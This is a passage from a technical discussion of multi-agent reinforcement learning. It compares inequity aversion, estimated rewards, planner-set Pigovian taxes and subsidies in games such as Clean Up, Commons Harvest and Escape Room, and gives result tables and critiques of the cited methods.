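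The two weights also have different effects in longer games. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, a dislike of being ahead makes agents share the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, and each agent can fire a beam that penalizes whoever it hits. A dislike of being behind gives agents a reason to fire at whoever is ahead. Because this closes the gap by making another agent worse off, a dislike of being behind is a poor fit for a designer who wants to reduce costs to others.

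### Estimating the others' rewards

Inequity-averse agents need to know everyone's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues replaced these rewards with the estimates described earlier, which each agent makes using a model of its own reward. They tested the estimates with inequity aversion, simple benevolence (a weight on the others' average outcome) and social value orientation, which fixes the ratio between an agent's own outcome and the others'.

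The agent can use the estimate to add a social term to the reward, as a value target would, or to change how strongly each action counts in its policy update without changing the reward. Ordinary deep Q-learning has no separate policy to update in this way, so only the first method applies directly.

The reward version can also include a look-ahead, which adds the agent's estimate of what the other agent will earn from its next position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks far behind, although apples will soon grow for it. In the lever game, Escape Room, benevolent agents without the look-ahead never opened the door. No agent had received the reward of 10 for leaving, so no reward model had learned to predict it.

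The table shows total reward and, after the slash, the reward of the poorest agent. Each figure is an average over eight training runs that were not used to choose the settings. Clean Up has five agents and Commons Harvest has seven.

| Agents | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the reward | 1,512 / 0 | −1,604 / −522 |
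| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0 |

In Clean Up, benevolent agents with access to the true rewards gathered the most apples, but the two agents with the fewest apples did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them got none. A benevolent agent's reward counts an apple the same whoever eats it, so dividing the same apples more fairly doesn't increase that reward. Inequity-averse agents using estimates of the rewards gathered 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the work much more evenly.

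The agents with estimated rewards did better than the inequity-averse agents with true rewards, but this doesn't show that estimates are better, because only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead. Without it, they produced about half as much, which is less than the 964 produced with true rewards.

Most versions did badly in Commons Harvest. The large negative averages come from agents firing beams at one another, and the runs varied so much that the margins of error exceed the averages. The lowest-scoring agent's score was highest, at 31, in a control that rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored the other agents. With nine agents, all but one of the versions with a social term collapsed.

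The look-ahead also brings back some circular care. In the reward version, u includes the agent's concern for others. The value network learns the discounted sum of u, and its output becomes part of the next u. Suppose all agents are benevolent with weight a and in identical positions, γ is 0.99, and the running sums keep 90% of their value at each step. The formulas then imply that each extra unit of u adds 9.9a to the next estimate of u, so the values grow without limit if a is above about 0.1. Mohamed and colleagues don't discuss this loop, but they found that benevolent agents with the look-ahead stopped harvesting in Commons Harvest when the weights were larger, though this may have other causes.

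In Escape Room, even when five agents reached the best possible total reward, the same three took the penalty for pulling the lever every time. The researchers therefore added a record of past rewards that reduces the gains of an agent that has been ahead. In the inequity-averse version, the lowest-scoring agent went from losing 1 per episode to gaining 1.27, while the total fell from 17 to 13. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was to pull the lever. Each pulled it 35% of the time, and exactly three of the five did so on the first step in 18% of episodes.

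During training, each agent still sees the others' observations and actions, though not their rewards. Each agent also has to evaluate every other agent's experience, so doubling the size of the group roughly quadruples the computation. Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings using only two or three training runs, and they warn that their explanations for the differences between versions are mostly untested. All the agents in a run used the same method, so the results don't show how an agent using it would fare among selfish ones.

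### Taxes set by a planner

A designer can change the payoffs of agents' actions instead of making the agents weigh costs to others. Economists call a charge equal to the harm an action does to others a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator lowers the other's payoff from 3 to 0, so the tax is 3. Defecting then yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector lowers the other's payoff from 5 to 1, so the tax is 4. Defecting then yields −3 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. The effect on the agent's choice is the same as with w = 1 or a difference reward.

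Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, train a further agent, the tax planner, to set such taxes. (The name stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax.) At each step, the planner sees the whole state and everyone's actions, and chooses a tax rate θᵢ and a share of the revenue δᵢ for each agent. That agent's reward becomes

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ × (sum over all agents j of θⱼrⱼ)

The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' original rewards, and an extra training term keeps payments close to revenue. The other agents learn from r̂ᵢ plus the discounted best value of the next state, as in an ordinary value target.

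Suppose the planner takes 60% of a lone defector's payoff of 5 and gives it to the cooperator. The defector keeps 2 and the cooperator gets 3. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, although neither agent gives any weight to the other's payoff. Selfish partners can't exploit a cooperator, because the tax applies to them too.

The paper's formal definition of the tax is less convincing. It defines an agent's externality as the best possible total reward minus the total that follows from the agent's action. For a lone defector that is 6 − 5 = 1, because the defector's gain of 2 offsets most of the other agent's loss of 3. A tax of 1 would leave the defector with 4, still more than the 3 it would get if both cooperated. Read literally, the formula also adds this 1 to the reward instead of subtracting it. The experiments don't depend on this definition, because the planner learns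 its tax rates by trial and error.

The two theorems that support the method leave out the main difficulty of this setting. One treats the other agents' actions as part of the environment, and the other ignores the agents' influence on one another. In practice the planner is also learning, and every change in its rates changes the other agents' targets.

In Escape Room, Hua and colleagues report that their method quickly reached the best possible totals, which are 9 with two agents and 8 with three. In Clean Up with two agents, it came close to the best result on both maps, while inequity-averse agents did so only on the smaller one. With five agents on a larger map, it beat all three comparison methods, which didn't include inequity aversion. In one example episode, one agent cleaned full-time and received large payments, two divided their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two only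 harvested and paid heavy taxes. The paper presents most of these results as learning curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

### Paying an agent not to do harm

A subsidy for a harmless action can replace a tax on a harmful one. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, calculates the smallest payment that makes an agent choose action a:

payment(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

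The delivery robot would go round the garden for any payment above 7.1 − 3.851 = 3.249. The neighbour would lose 5 if it crossed, so she could pay slightly more than 3.249 and still be better off by about 1.75. The payment moves reward from her to the robot without changing their total. But it makes the victim pay to avoid harm, and it rewards agents for being ready to do harm.

Helou proposes finding these payments by trial and error and then using them to steer the agent. The average loss in total welfare provably shrinks towards zero over time, provided that the agent learns to respond well to the payments it is offered and keeps visiting every state.

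The accompanying simulation is much simpler. One agent moves along a line towards a goal. It can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that reduces existing pollution. The agent only values reaching the goal quickly, and pollution harms another party, the principal. Using ordinary Q-learning with a table, the agent mostly went fast. When the principal paid a fixed subsidy for detours, the agent took more of them early in each episode, pollution fell and total welfare rose.

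Helou reports these results only as curves. The simulation also has just one learner, because the subsidy never changes. It therefore shows that Q-learning responds to incentives, but doesn't test the proposed method or the problem of several agents learning at once.

Taxes and subsidies require different powers and information than a change to the agent's own target:

| | Care in the agent's own target | Planner's tax | Subsidy |
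|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The designer of each agent | Someone who can change every agent's reward | Whoever is willing to pay |
| What they need to know | The others' rewards, or estimates of them | Everyone's rewards and actions | How much the agent gains from the harmful action |
| What happens if one agent is selfish | It can exploit agents that always cooperate | It pays the tax like the others | It accepts the payment if it is large enough |

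A robot's designer usually controls only that robot, so adding other agents' costs to that robot's target may be the only option. Where one company runs a whole fleet, a planner that taxes the robots' rewards is realistic, and it protects considerate robots from selfish ones. The replay memory should then store untaxed rewards, as it should when the penalty weight changes, so that old transitions are taxed at the latest rates.
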